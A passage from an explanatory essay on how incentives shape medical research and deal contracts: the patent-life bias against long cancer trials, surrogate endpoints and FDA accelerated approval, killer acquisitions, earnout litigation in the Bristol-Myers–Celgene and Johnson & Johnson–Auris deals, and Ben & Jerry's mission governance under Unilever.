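Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much the wait for results can vary. A company, Cougar Biotechnology, paid for a trial that followed men whose cancer had spread for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for one that followed men with localised tumours for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

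Budish and colleagues compare the time during which a company can profit from a drug with the time during which the drug is useful to patients. If the drug takes t years to reach the market, the protected years make up

1 − δ^(20 − t)

of its useful life. The symbol δ is the weight of each year relative to the year before. It is below 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and because a better drug may come along. If δ is 0.95, the company can profit from 58 per cent of the drug's useful life after three years of trials, but from only 10 per cent after 18 years. If the trials take 20 years or more, the share is zero, however many lives the drug saves.

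This calculation assumes that the company is as patient as society. If the company discounts each successive year by a further 5 per cent, the shares fall to 36 and 4 per cent, which makes the long trial look even worse beside the short one.

The model's examples are a vaccine that prevents prostate cancer when given to men at 20, and a drug that extends dying patients' lives from six months to eight. The vaccine would do far more good, but its patent might expire before the trials ended. Perfectly patient investors who valued both projects correctly could therefore still prefer the drug. As in Baker's distortion model, profit weights the two kinds of research wrongly.

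### Fewer trials where patients live longer

Most cancer trials have to show that a drug extends life, so Budish and colleagues used patients' survival as a guide to how long a trial would take. They did this because nobody can count the trials that companies decided not to run. They matched a National Cancer Institute register of trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of American patients, and grouped both datasets by type of cancer and how far it had spread.

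| Patients in the trial | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Poor, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer is still localised | About 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | About 500 |

Budish and colleagues found that, across 201 groups of patients, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9 per cent fewer trials. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes this pattern. It found that companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that most patients with three of these survive for five years even at stage III. But these four cancers are also among the most common, and when Budish and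 colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, the pattern strengthened to 11 per cent fewer trials.

There could still be an innocent explanation, since scientists might have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers, or patients might be less willing to pay for treatment. Blood cancers provide a test, because regulators have long accepted blood counts and bone marrow measurements as evidence that a leukaemia drug works. Measurements that stand in for survival are called surrogate endpoints, and they allow a company to finish a trial without waiting for patients to die.

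For blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. It should have fallen if science or demand explained the shortage of trials for other cancers. Overall, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, the numbers were similar, which makes it less likely that blood cancers have more trials simply because they are easier to study.

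A government that cared only about health would also prefer quick trials to slow ones, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 per cent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 per cent fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all had public funding.

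About half of the trials had no sponsor listed in the register, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Public funders may also choose long trials because companies avoid them. That would exaggerate the difference in preferences, but companies would still be leaving useful research undone.

The history of cancer prevention shows the same pattern. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancers, and each relied on a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. Cervical cancer vaccines, for example, reached the market because researchers could count infections with the virus that causes the disease.

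### The estimate of 890,000 life-years

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials. They assume that with shorter trials, survival from other cancers would have improved between 1973 and 2003 as much as it did for blood cancers with the same starting survival rate. Five-year survival would then have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, a rise from zero to 100 per cent in five-year survival adds 8.1 years of life, so the average patient would have gained 0.132 × 8.1 = 1.07 years. To get the total, they multiply the gain for each type and stage of cancer by its number of patients and add up the results.

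The estimate is very rough. If a year of life is valued at $100,000, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life. The interval also assumes that blood cancers are a fair guide to what would have happened with other cancers. If blood cancer treatments improved faster for some other reason, the true loss is smaller.

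Some of the loss occurs because long trials delay everyone's research, including research by a government with no interest in profit, so companies and patents are not to blame for all of it. The figure is better evidence of the value of a reliable shortcut than of the harm done by judging research by its profits.

### Short patents or impatient companies

Budish and colleagues say their results cannot show whether short patents or corporate impatience matters more. Either would lead companies to avoid long trials. The scarcity of private trials longer than 20 years fits the patent explanation well, but it is also consistent with impatience.

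If the patent system is to blame, the government could start a drug's protection when it reaches the market. American law already does something similar for biological drugs, which get 12 years of protection from approval. It also restores up to five years of patent life to some companies, at half a year for each year of trials. Such rules would not reduce impatience, but research subsidies and reliable surrogate endpoints would help whichever cause is to blame.

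Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, offers indirect evidence on impatience by comparing companies that listed on a stock market with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after listing would mislead, as he explained in *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A company may list just after a breakthrough, and its next inventions would probably be less impressive anyway. To avoid comparing strong companies with weak ones, he used swings in the NASDAQ index during the weeks when banks were gathering orders for the shares. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

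Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reported that the quality of companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent in the five years after listing. Companies that stayed private showed no such fall. Inventors at listed companies were about 18 per cent more likely to leave, and the patent quality of those who stayed fell by 48 per cent. However, listed companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside, and Bernstein described the result as a trade-off.

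His findings are suggestive, but they do not separate impatience from other explanations. Inventors may leave because listing has made them rich. A frequently cited patent is not necessarily useful to patients, and the sample was not limited to drug companies. Almost a third of the listings withdrawn between 1985 and 2003 were withdrawn in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, so the comparison depends heavily on one unusual year. As Budish and colleagues point out, Bernstein also had no direct measure of how long the companies' projects would take to reach the market.

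A change of owner can also end a drug project, even one with short trials. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines drug companies that buy potential competitors. A buyer that already sells a similar drug would lose some sales if the new drug succeeded, so it may earn more by buying the project and dropping it. The data covered more than 35,000 drug projects over 21 years, according to Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions*.

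Cunningham and colleagues found that acquired projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to be developed further if they overlapped with the buyer's own drugs. The effect was strongest when the buyer had few competitors or its patents were far from expiring. They estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of drug company acquisitions, about 50 a year, are of this kind. A disproportionate number were just small enough to escape antitrust scrutiny. Without these acquisitions, the number of drugs in development each year would be about 5 per cent higher.

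A buyer might instead drop an overlapping project because its own is better, and nobody can observe the motive directly. Cunningham and colleagues reject this explanation. The dependence on competition and the cluster of deals below the antitrust thresholds support them, since neither has an obvious connection with a drug's scientific merit. But their estimate of lost drugs is incomplete as a measure of what acquisitions do to research. Investors in companies like Pharmasset put up money partly because a larger company might buy them out. (Sellers sometimes try to protect a project by writing approval deadlines into the merger contract.)

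### Approving drugs on earlier results

If long trials deter companies, regulators could let them sell drugs based on earlier results. This has worked well for heart disease. A decades-long, publicly funded study of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks. Later trials helped to confirm that these were good surrogates for heart attacks and deaths, so companies could win approval for most of the main heart drugs without waiting to count those outcomes. Budish and colleagues argue that public money was important because a company that validates a surrogate endpoint pays the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit.

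The FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat cancer and other serious diseases since 1992. A company can sell a drug if it improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* describes the two most common surrogates in cancer. Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30 per cent, and progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

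A surrogate that used to predict survival accurately can fail once people try to change it. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more of the protein PSA in their blood, but PSA does not drive the cancer. A drug might lower PSA without helping the patient, just as paracetamol can lower a fever without curing pneumonia. A drug may also shrink tumours but be so toxic that patients die sooner. The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) acknowledges that this has happened in several development programmes.

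Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, counting each approved use of a drug separately. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was still unknown. The FDA had given full approval to 51 of the 90, but had again relied on surrogate endpoints for 26 of those. Companies had withdrawn 16.

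Patients care about quality of life as well as survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials of drugs that first received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Survival improved in 34 of them. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The true number could be higher, because most trials did not report on it. However, Naci and colleagues cite research that found quality-of-life benefits for fewer than 5 per cent of all cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2020.

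Despite these results, surrogate endpoints may still be useful. For leukaemia, the extra trials they made possible seem to have led to longer lives. But a regulator that rewards tumour shrinkage before anyone has checked that it predicts survival will get more drugs that shrink tumours, and only some will help patients live longer.

### What waiting costs

A patient with a fatal cancer may die before a survival trial ends. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates the years of life that faster approval of particular drugs could have saved. Nivolumab extends median survival in one type of lung cancer by 0.27 years, and about 45,000 North Americans a year could benefit. Approving it a year earlier could have saved up to 12,000 years of life there.

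The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that every eligible patient gets the drug, and it starts from drugs that turned out to work, which a regulator cannot identify in advance. Naci and colleagues also included the failures. They estimated that early access gave 76,164 extra years of life to about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life.

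The average combines very different results. An extra year of life cost about $26,000 for melanoma but $4.5 million for breast cancer, because the 31,000 breast cancer patients gained an average of less than three weeks each. Breast cancer drugs that did not extend life also kept their provisional status for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 for those that did, so more patients took them in the meantime.

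An industry-funded study put the total gain in the United States at 263,000 years of life. Its figure should be higher because it covered more than Medicare patients. Naci and colleagues object that it excluded 47 per cent of eligible approvals and relied partly on studies without random assignment. But even their own lower estimate is a substantial benefit, and a rule requiring proof that drugs extend survival would have delayed it. Some patients would rather accept the uncertainty than wait, while others want evidence first.

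Surrogate endpoints may be most useful in early cancer and prevention, where they can save a decade. They are less needed when most patients die within a year or so, because a trial can then measure survival fairly quickly. In September 2026, the newsletter The Cancer Letter reported that Tagrisso, taken after surgery for one type of early lung cancer, still showed a survival benefit over a placebo after eight years. Few companies would begin such a trial if they couldn't sell the drug until the eight-year results arrived. But the same long wait makes it hard to establish that a surrogate for early cancer is reliable.

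### Recent changes to the American rules

American regulators have kept accelerated approval but now press companies to check a drug's benefit sooner. A law passed in December 2022 allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (FDA draft, January 2025) says the agency will generally require this. The company must have begun enrolling patients, set a reasonable completion date and shown that it can meet that date. There are exceptions for some rare diseases.

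Starting the confirmatory trial early matters because once patients can get the new drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive the older treatment. But the rule can delay a good drug. According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*, Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's head of oncology, accepted this and said the agency would refuse even a drug that had proved safe and effective if its confirmatory trial was not under way.

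The FDA's August 2025 draft on survival goes further, asking companies to make survival the main result of a trial when feasible and to check in every randomised cancer trial that the drug does not shorten lives. It accepts that survival is often impractical as the main result where patients live for a long time. In OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, the cancer researcher Bishal Gyawali pointed out that checking for harm is a weaker test than looking for benefit. A drug that leaves survival unchanged would pass the check for harm. *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that others who commented on the draft wanted more freedom to choose endpoints. Neither draft is legally binding.

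Approvals in 2026 still relied on early results. In November the FDA granted accelerated approval to a form of amivantamab for advanced head and neck cancer, based on a 42 per cent response rate. The confirmatory trial was already under way, according to OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026). The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports that Tazverik was withdrawn for two cancers in June 2026, after its confirmatory trial raised a safety concern.

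The new rules leave one financial incentive largely unchanged. Naci and colleagues cite evidence that the prices of cancer drugs with accelerated approval do not rise when a later trial shows longer survival. A company therefore gains little in price from proving the benefit, and it could lose the product if the result is disappointing. Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare pay less for these drugs until a trial shows that patients benefit.

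## Drug and device milestones that ended in court

When one medical company buys another, the two often disagree about the prospects of a product still in development. They can still agree on a deal by making part of the price depend on how the product fares. The buyer pays some of the money at once and the rest, called a milestone payment, only if, for example, the FDA approves the product by a certain date. Lawyers call this arrangement an earnout. The American companies Bristol-Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson both completed such deals in 2019. Both missed milestones and then faced lawsuits on behalf of the sellers' former shareholders, alleging that they had not tried hard enough.

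### Why companies agree to milestones

Suppose the buyer and sellers of a company agree that its existing business is worth $2 billion and that its one experimental drug would add $1 billion if the FDA approved it. The sellers put the chance of approval at 80 per cent, so they want $2.8 billion. The buyer puts it at 40 per cent and will pay no more than $2.4 billion. A price of $2 billion now and $1 billion on approval suits them both, because the buyer expects to pay $2.4 billion and the sellers expect to receive $2.8 billion. Accepting this deal also makes the sellers' optimism more believable, since owners who privately doubted the drug would hold out for more money upfront.

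If the company has thousands of shareholders, the buyer can give each of them a contingent value right (CVR), a security that pays out if the milestones are met. Holders can sometimes trade these rights on a stock exchange. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, an agent manages the rights and in some circumstances acts for the holders, and most recent CVRs pay only in cash.

After the sale, the buyer controls the product's development and may have a reason to delay it. In the example, a drug approved the day before the deadline costs the buyer $1 billion more than the same drug approved the day after. Goodhart's law usually involves people who push a measure up because they gain when it rises, but here the buyer controls the measure and gains if it falls slightly short. Sellers know this, so they often insist on an efforts clause, a promise about how hard the buyer will try.

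### The Celgene rights and a drug approved 36 days late

Bristol-Myers agreed to buy Celgene, a rival drug company, in January 2019. Much of Celgene's value lay in drugs close to approval, and the month before, the two companies had reached an impasse over what those drugs were worth. Cohen Milstein's *In re Bristol-Myers Squibb Company CVR Securities Litigation* (2022), a complaint filed for investors in the contingent value rights (CVRs) that resolved the impasse, describes the negotiation. Celgene proposed a CVR that would pay $2 for each of five drugs the FDA approved. Bristol-Myers refused to pay anything unless every drug on the list met its deadline. They settled on a single payment of $9, due only if all three drugs on a shorter list met their deadlines.

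Celgene shareholders received one Bristol-Myers share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right (CVR) for each share they owned, according to *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The CVRs would have cost Bristol-Myers about $6.4 billion in total. The deadlines below come from Bristol-Myers Squibb's *Contingent Value Rights Agreement* (2019).

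| Drug | Disease | Deadline | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozanimod | Relapsing multiple sclerosis | 31 December 2020 | March 2020 |
| Liso-cel | Large B-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer | 31 December 2020 | 5 February 2021 |
| Ide-cel | Multiple myeloma, another blood cancer | 31 March 2021 | March 2021 |

The all-or-nothing rule made the payment less likely than it may have looked. If each drug had an independent 90 per cent chance of approval in time, the chance of all three was 73 per cent. The rule also raised the reward for delay. Under the final terms, one drug approved one day late would save Bristol-Myers the full $6.4 billion, compared with about $1.4 billion for a late approval under Celgene's proposal.

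Liso-cel, now sold as Breyanzi, is a treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, which a laboratory alters to attack the cancer. The FDA had given it several designations meant to speed up its review, and Celgene had expected approval by mid-2020. The investors' complaint alleges that Bristol-Myers deliberately slowed the process down. Its account runs as follows:

- In December 2019, four weeks after completing the purchase, Bristol-Myers sent the FDA the part of the application that dealt with manufacturing. It contained only summaries of some important tests, which the FDA found inadequate.
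- Bristol-Myers supplied the missing data in April 2020. There was so much of it that the FDA moved its target date from August to November and put off inspections of two factories from June to October and December.
- The inspectors found basic faults at both factories. Bristol-Myers' first replies were unclear, and it did not complete them until 18 December, less than two weeks before the deadline.

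The review took 415 days, nearly twice as long as the reviews of three similar therapies. A rival company applied a week before Bristol-Myers and won approval seven months earlier. The complaint cites a former FDA reviewer who thought the omissions were too obvious for such an experienced company to have made by accident. Fierce Pharma reported that UMB Bank, which sued on behalf of all the holders, called leaving mandatory information out of the first filing a "highly atypical decision".

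In November 2020 Bristol-Myers Squibb announced that pandemic travel restrictions had prevented the FDA from inspecting a contractor's factory in Texas. The day after the deadline, Bristol-Myers Squibb (2021) called the drug a top priority and said it and the contractor had answered the Texas inspectors within eight days. In the same statement, the company told holders that their rights had expired worthless.

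The company had a motive. If liso-cel had been earning $1 billion a year, 36 days of sales would have been worth about $99 million, less than a sixtieth of the payment it avoided. The evidence that it delayed the drug on purpose is weaker. Bristol-Myers filed the defective documents only four weeks after taking over, so Celgene's staff had presumably prepared much of the material while they still expected to share in the payment. The FDA also chose the inspection dates, which would have made it hard to plan a delay of a few weeks. The faults at the factories are harder to explain away, because Bristol-Myers had gained several months to prepare for the inspections and the pandemic does not account for the condition of the sites. (The faster rival was probably Tecartus, from Gilead's subsidiary Kite, which already made a similar therapy at a factory the FDA had licensed.)

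How much patients lost is also uncertain. Two similar therapies were already available, although Celgene had told investors that liso-cel worked better and had fewer serious side effects. A delay of several months could still matter a great deal to someone with an aggressive lymphoma.

### Five years of argument over who may sue

No court has yet decided whether Bristol-Myers tried hard enough. Most of the litigation has been about whether the right party brought the case.

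Under the agreement, the rights holders depended on a trustee, initially Equiniti, to sue for a breach. In December 2020, as the deadline approached, one of the largest investors publicly called for Equiniti to be replaced, suggesting that it had ties to Bristol-Myers. Investors holding more than half of the rights signed a document appointing UMB Bank, and Bristol-Myers announced the change in January 2021.

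UMB sued that June. A year later Judge Jesse Furman let the case go ahead, finding that UMB had "the better reading" of the contract, as Law360's *UMB Bank, N.A. v. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company* reported. Nearly two and a half years into the case, Bristol-Myers raised a new objection. The agreement allowed only registered holders to replace the trustee, and nearly all the rights were registered to a central depository that holds securities for investors. The investors who signed owned the rights but weren't on the register.

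In September 2024 Furman accepted this argument and dismissed the case. Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024) quotes his remark that UMB had "no one to blame for that result but itself". UMB had its appointment confirmed and sued again in November, this time for $6.7 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Faces Renewed, $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). A year later Furman ruled that Bristol-Myers had to answer the new suit. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that the suit includes a claim that the company acted in bad faith by removing the rights from the New York Stock Exchange.

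On 13 August 2026 the Second Circuit revived the first suit as well. Equiniti had explicitly told Bristol-Myers that none of the signatories was a registered holder. Bristol-Myers asked for proof that they owned the rights, received it and accepted UMB as trustee, so the judges held that the company could not object years later. Both suits are now before the trial court. In late October, UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* page, where the trustee posts rulings, listed nothing after the August decision.

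In May 2025, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a securities fraud suit by the investors who alleged deliberate delay, because they had not adequately alleged the necessary intent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025). UMB's main claim is for breach of contract. For that claim, it has to show that Bristol-Myers made less effort than it had promised and that the drug would otherwise have met the deadline, but it does not need to prove fraud.

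Only investors have a right to sue in these cases. The agreement gave lymphoma patients no rights, although they had the most to lose from a late approval.

### The Auris surgical robots

The second deal did lead to a trial. In April 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash. Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026) attributes the purchase to the rise of robotic surgery. The sellers could receive up to $2.35 billion more if two robots reached regulatory and sales milestones. One robot, iPlatform, was still in development and was meant for abdominal surgery. The other, Monarch, steers a thin instrument through the airways to reach suspicious spots in the lungs.

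The regulatory milestones required 510(k) clearance, a kind of FDA permission that a manufacturer obtains by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is usually quicker than getting approval for a new type of device.

Johnson & Johnson promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones. The merger agreement defined this notoriously vague phrase as matching the company's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. The company could consider factors such as safety, cost and competition, but not the money it would owe the sellers.

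In September 2024, after a trial, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Johnson & Johnson had broken this promise almost from the start. The company already had a stake in a competing robot called Verb. Soon after the purchase, it tested iPlatform against Verb in a contest called Project Manhattan, which took the Auris engineers away from the work required for the milestones. iPlatform won, but Johnson & Johnson still merged the two programmes and used iPlatform largely as a source of parts for the combined project.

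The judge also found that Johnson & Johnson had committed fraud over one of the Monarch milestones, worth $100 million. During the negotiations, the company had presented that payment as close to certain. It had not told Auris that a patient had died in a study of the Johnson & Johnson device to be used with Monarch, or that the FDA was looking into the death.

Johnson & Johnson argued that the contract gave it wide discretion and that iPlatform had serious technical problems. A company that buys an unfinished robot needs freedom to redesign it, and combining two development teams can be sensible. But Johnson & Johnson had agreed to treat iPlatform as a priority, and its own records showed how it treated priority products. The court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

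The main issue on appeal arose from the FDA's decision, after the sale, that robots like iPlatform would have to use De Novo, a more demanding route for devices with no close equivalent on the market. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) records that no milestone was reached after that change. The trial judge had applied the implied covenant of good faith, which lets a court supply a missing term when a gap in a contract would defeat what both sides expected when they signed. She held that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued the first iPlatform milestone through De Novo.

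The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that part of her decision in January 2026 (*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). It held that the implied covenant did not oblige the buyer to pursue a different approval once the one named in the contract had become unavailable (Crofton, Croke and Lin, 2026, *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award*). About $300 million of the damages related to this milestone, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The court upheld most of the other findings, including fraud (Potter Anderson, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). The final judgment was for about $811 million, which Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, calls the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

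Courts help fill the gaps in incomplete contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, but Delaware's judges are less ready to do so for companies with expensive lawyers. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2026) stresses how narrow the doctrine is. This caution is justified because Auris and Johnson & Johnson could have named a substitute for 510(k) clearance, and they might have agreed on a different price if they had.

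Even so, the result is odd for a milestone that was supposed to reflect medical progress. iPlatform would have missed the first milestone even if it had passed the FDA's harder test and every hospital in America had adopted it. The $811 million compensates former shareholders for a robot that surgeons never got to use.

### Whose effort sets the standard

Efforts clauses usually compare the buyer's conduct either with its own normal practice or with that of similar companies. The Celgene and Auris contracts used the buyer's own practice. The contracts for two other drug deals, Sanofi's purchase of Genzyme in 2011 and Alexion's purchase of Syntimmune in 2018, used the practice of similar companies.

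| Deal | Standard | Decisive words | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers and Celgene | The buyer's own practice | "normally used by such Person in the exercise of its reasonable business discretion" | Two suits pending |
| Johnson & Johnson and Auris | The buyer's own practice | its usual practice for "priority medical device products" | Buyer liable |
| Alexion and Syntimmune | Similar companies | "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope" | Buyer liable |
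| Sanofi and Genzyme | The industry | "normally used by Persons in the pharmaceutical business" | Settled |

A standard based on the buyer's own practice gives a court evidence to examine, because the company has budgets, schedules and emails from its other projects. But a slow or careless company promises very little under such a standard, and the strength of the promise also depends on which projects serve as the comparison. The word "priority" tied Johnson & Johnson to the way it treated its most important devices. The Celgene agreement compares liso-cel with any Bristol-Myers product of similar market potential at a similar stage, and allows for profitability and "other relevant factors". Its definition of diligent efforts leaves unclear whether the company could count the $6.4 billion payment as one of those factors, which would make the promise much weaker.

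The choice of standard also determines which evidence is useful. The investors' complaint compares liso-cel's 415-day review with the FDA's reviews of three similar therapies, which is a comparison with the industry. For a contract based on the buyer's own practice, the more relevant figure in the complaint is that liso-cel's review took two months longer than that of any other original therapy Celgene or Bristol-Myers had submitted in the previous six years, and nearly twice their average. Bristol-Myers could reply that none of those earlier products was a living-cell therapy reviewed during a pandemic.

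Under an industry standard, a careless buyer is still accountable, but the court has to judge it against a hypothetical company. Alexion had paid $400 million for Syntimmune and promised up to $800 million more as the company's antibody for autoimmune diseases progressed. AstraZeneca then bought Alexion and looked for savings, and Alexion dropped the antibody in 2021. In September 2024 the Court of Chancery held that this broke the contract, because in its view a similar company without AstraZeneca's savings target would have carried on. This reasoning protects sellers when the buyer is itself acquired. But every real drug company has its own pressures, and a judge has to decide which of them the hypothetical company would share.

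One payment in the Genzyme case depended on the FDA approving the multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada by the end of March 2014. The agency rejected the drug in December 2013 and approved it in November 2014, more than seven months after the deadline. The trustee alleged that Sanofi had neglected Lemtrada, partly in favour of its own multiple sclerosis drug. Sanofi denied this and settled in 2019 for $315 million, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

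Sanofi and Johnson & Johnson each had a competing product when they acquired the seller's. Cunningham and colleagues found that acquired drug projects were less likely to be developed further in this situation. An efforts clause gives sellers some protection against this, but a judgment may take years, and by then the product may be out of date.

### Exact triggers and vague duties

With an exact trigger such as FDA approval, nobody has to judge anybody's sincerity, because the approval is a public event with a date. OpenAI and Microsoft have made contract terms depend on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is much harder to date. If the Celgene agreement had contained the three deadlines and no duty to try, the matter would have ended on 1 January 2021, but Bristol-Myers would have been free to delay liso-cel until the new year.

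An exact trigger also covers only what the parties thought to include. FDA approval for any relapsed or treatment-resistant form of one type of lymphoma was enough for the liso-cel milestone, however few patients the approval covered. The FDA can approve a cancer drug based on a surrogate endpoint, so the payment could fall due before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. The payment did not depend on how many people received the drug or could afford it. The parties foresaw some ways of avoiding payment. For example, if Bristol-Myers sold one of the three drugs to another company, that drug's milestone would count as met. They apparently did not foresee a dispute over whether the owners of the rights could replace the trustee.

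A duty to try covers situations nobody foresaw, but someone then has to work out what a sincere effort would have looked like. In the Celgene case, a court may have to decide what Bristol-Myers would have filed in December 2019 if it had been diligent, when the FDA would then have inspected the factories, and whether approval would have followed by the end of 2020. The court has not begun to consider these questions, nearly six years after the deadline.

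The buyer also holds most of the evidence. The Celgene agreement requires Bristol-Myers to take reasonable steps to keep records detailed enough for holders to tell whether it has complied. This requirement is useful, and charters and mission statements seldom include one like it. But it does little to help holders who can see the records only after a trustee has sued and a judge has let the case proceed.

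### What lawyers now recommend

Since the Auris ruling, law firms have mostly advised their clients to write more down. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) state the lesson in their title, *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) passes on the advice to plan for even a remote possibility that a regulator will abolish, replace or change the approval the parties have named. McGuireWoods' *Lessons for Life Sciences Dealmakers* warns buyers that efforts clauses "have teeth".

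This advice has drawbacks. A milestone that accepts 510(k) clearance "or its equivalent" would have helped the Auris sellers, but it can lead to disputes over what counts as equivalent. A longer list of named approvals avoids that dispute but takes longer to negotiate, and the list may still not cover the next change at the FDA. A strict efforts clause limits the buyer's freedom to cancel a poor product or combine it with a better one, so a careful buyer will offer less for the company. The clause could also keep scientists working on a product that the buyer would have been right to abandon, while patients wait for something better.

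Under some contracts, an arbitrator or an expert decides milestone disputes instead of a court. Bristol-Myers has been in a separate dispute over $450 million in milestone payments for Padlock Therapeutics, which it bought in 2016. In 2025 a Delaware judge sent most of that case to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers' $450 Million Earnout Pay Fight Sent to Arbitrator* (2025). An arbitrator who knows the drug industry may understand the evidence better than a judge. But the two sides first had to litigate whether their contract called for an arbitrator or for an expert with a narrower role. Arbitration is also usually private, so other companies learn little from the result.

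The parties could also reduce the reward for delay. Separate payments for each drug, as Celgene first proposed, would have cut the amount at stake on liso-cel by more than three quarters. Alternatively, the payment could shrink gradually after the deadline. If the $9 had fallen evenly to zero over two years, the holders would still have received about $8.56 when the FDA approved liso-cel 36 days late. But each day of delay would have saved Bristol-Myers almost $9 million, while a drug that earns $1 billion a year brings in less than $3 million a day. To make delay unprofitable for such a drug, the reduction would have to be spread over more than six years, and the deadline would then have little effect.

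## Ben and Jerry's: a social mission written into a merger agreement

The Celgene and Auris contracts covered a few years of product development. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the companies signed a contract meant to protect its social mission indefinitely. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the business in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending and gay rights. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Clark (2000), in *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*, put the price at $326 million and reported that both companies had pledged not to compromise the mission.

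### Who decides what

Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, later gave a court the text of the merger agreement. Unilever chose only two of the board's eleven members, one of them the chief executive, and the independent directors chose their own successors. The main terms were these:

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" for the objectives of the "historical social mission", "as they may evolve from time to time" |
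| Brand | The board can stop the chief executive from introducing products, approving marketing or licensing the trademark in ways it "reasonably determines" to be inconsistent with the brand's "Essential Integrity" |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it and the board cannot agree |
| Chief executive | Unilever, after "good faith consultation" with one or two directors |
| Removal of an independent director | Unilever, but only if a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing |

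*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes a companion agreement that gave Unilever primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything not allocated to the board. Ben & Jerry's would give at least $1.1 million a year to charity for at least ten years. The two companies also promised to agree on measures of social performance, called Social Metrics, which Ben & Jerry's would try to raise faster than its sales.

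Many decisions involve both the mission and operations, so the division of powers left many of them open to dispute. Unilever and the directors argued in private for two decades. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected that the closure would betray the mission.

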